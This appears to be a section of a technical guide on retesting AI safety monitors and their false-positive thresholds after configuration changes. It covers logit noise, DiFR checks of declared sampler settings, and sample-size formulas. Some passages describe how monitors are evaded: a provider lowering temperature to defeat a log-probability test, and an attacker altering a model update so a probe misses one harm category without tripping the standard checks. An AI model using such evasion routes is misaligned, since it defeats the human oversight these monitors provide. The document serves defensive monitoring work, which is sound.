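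The comparison has to allow for numerical noise. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times alongside a changing set of other prompts and found small differences in the logits, even though the model and text were the same. The logit noise hardly varied with the token's probability. A small logit error $e$ on one token changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)e$, so an error of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.5 by 0.025 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.001. The log-probability changes by about $(1-p)e$, which is close to 0.1 for an improbable token. A tolerance that suits a verdict score can therefore be far too tight for a monitor that uses the lowest log-probability in an answer. An operator can measure how much variation to expect by repeating the test under normal load before anything changes.

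Small differences in a model's activations may not change the alarm rate much. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the activations differed slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

A larger limitation of re-scoring is that it cannot detect changes to the sampler's settings, because raw values for a fixed text do not depend on them. An operator has to generate new text to see the effect of a new temperature or top-p value.

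| What changed | Re-scoring fixed text, raw mode at the start | Generating new text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or steering | scores change | text can change |
| Log-probability mode, raw to processed | scores change, unless the sampler leaves the distribution unchanged | only the recorded scores change |
| Temperature, truncation or penalties | no change | text can change |
| Reasoning mode | changes only if the test includes the new context | text can change |
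| Maximum answer length | no change | text can change |

Generated text is harder to compare. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two runs of the same request rarely choose different next tokens while their earlier text matches, but once they do, a word-by-word comparison would show large differences even if the system hadn't changed. An operator can instead compare alarm rates, refusal rates and answer lengths over many prompts.

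### Checking outputs against a declared configuration

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to compare individual tokens despite the noise. Many engines, including vLLM, draw a token by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the largest total:

$$\text{total}_i = z_i + T g_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ the random number. A seed determines all the random numbers. Someone with the same model, settings and seed can therefore feed the finished text through a trusted copy and work out which token the sampler should have drawn at each step.

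In the three-token example, suppose the random numbers are 0.1 for "yes", 1.5 for "no" and 0.3 for "maybe". At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3, so the sampler should pick "no". At 0.5, they are 2.05, 1.75 and 0.15, so it should pick "yes". If a provider declares a temperature of 1 but uses 0.5, the checker finds "yes" where the declared temperature should give "no". The DiFR score for that token is the gap between the two totals at the declared temperature, 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4. Numerical noise usually changes the chosen token only when two totals are nearly tied, so it mostly produces small gaps.

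In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Many tokens also match when the configuration is wrong, so the method averages the scores of many tokens after capping extreme values. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing altered configurations of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones, by the number of tokens checked.

| Alteration | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
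| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

This was the hardest of the three models tested, and the small temperature change was the hardest alteration to detect. With false positives limited to 1%, the average score could not detect it even from 10,000 tokens. The honest runs in this comparison came from different hardware setups, which produced more noise. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

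A simpler test, the average log-probability of the tokens, needs no seed and detected the temperature change across different hardware. But a provider could evade it. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original model's, this test did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights.

DiFR requires the model's weights, the seed and the details of the sampler, so customers cannot use it on a closed model. The researchers did not test it with speculative decoding or grammar masks. At temperature zero, DiFR needs no seed because every token should be the most probable one, but this version cannot verify the settings used at other temperatures.

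DiFR also cannot show whether the threshold is right. If another team changes the temperature and updates the declared configuration to match, every output passes the check, even though the monitor's alarm rate may have changed.

### A retest procedure

The following procedure combines these methods for a monitor with a target false-positive rate of 1%.

1. Store the configuration with the threshold. For both the watched model and any classifier, the record should include the weights and their precision, the tokenizer, prompt template and system prompt, the engine version and log-probability mode, the temperature, truncation rules and their order, logit edits, steering vectors and strengths, and the reasoning mode and length limits. It should contain the values that the server actually used, since a default can come from a model's configuration file. The operator also needs to keep the score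 formula and the calibration texts with their scores.

2. Retest whenever anything in the record changes. Other triggers are a fixed-text test outside its normal variation, an unexplained rise or fall in daily alarms, and a new group of users or type of request. A regular retest can catch changes that none of these reveal.

3. Re-score the stored texts under the new configuration and count the alarms. The difference from the old count shows how the change affects the number for a given text.

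4. Generate new answers to the stored prompts and count again. If the monitor looks for harmful or false answers, someone has to label the new ones, because a harmless prompt can still get a bad answer.

5. If the rate has moved, set a new threshold on half of the good cases from step 4 and measure the alarm rate on the other half. Measuring it on the cases that set the threshold would give about 1% automatically.

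The number of harmless cases depends on how precisely the operator wants to know the rate. For a true rate $p$ and a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

| Margin around 1% | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| ±0.5 percentage points | about 1,500 |
| ±0.2 percentage points | about 9,500 |
| ±0.1 percentage points | about 38,000 |

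In the opening example, a margin of 0.2 percentage points corresponds to 200 false alarms a day. Setting the threshold with the same precision takes about the same number of additional cases. With only 1,000 cases, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. The cases must also be independent, so ten turns from one conversation do not count as ten cases.

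Harmless cases cannot show whether the monitor still detects harmful requests. A monitor that gave every request a random score would pass the whole procedure, flagging 1% of the harmless requests and 1% of the harmful ones. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the reset brought the false-positive rate back to its target, but recall was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update.

To measure recall, the operator needs labelled harmful cases. If the true recall is 70%, 100 cases give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and about 320 cases reduce it to 5 points. If the monitor reads the model's answers, the operator also has to generate and label answers under the new configuration, because the model may now refuse requests it used to answer, or answer requests it used to refuse.

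The harmful cases should cover each type of harm separately. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful prompts. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC rule or the check on harmless scores. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed all three successes, but the attacker had not tried to evade that test.
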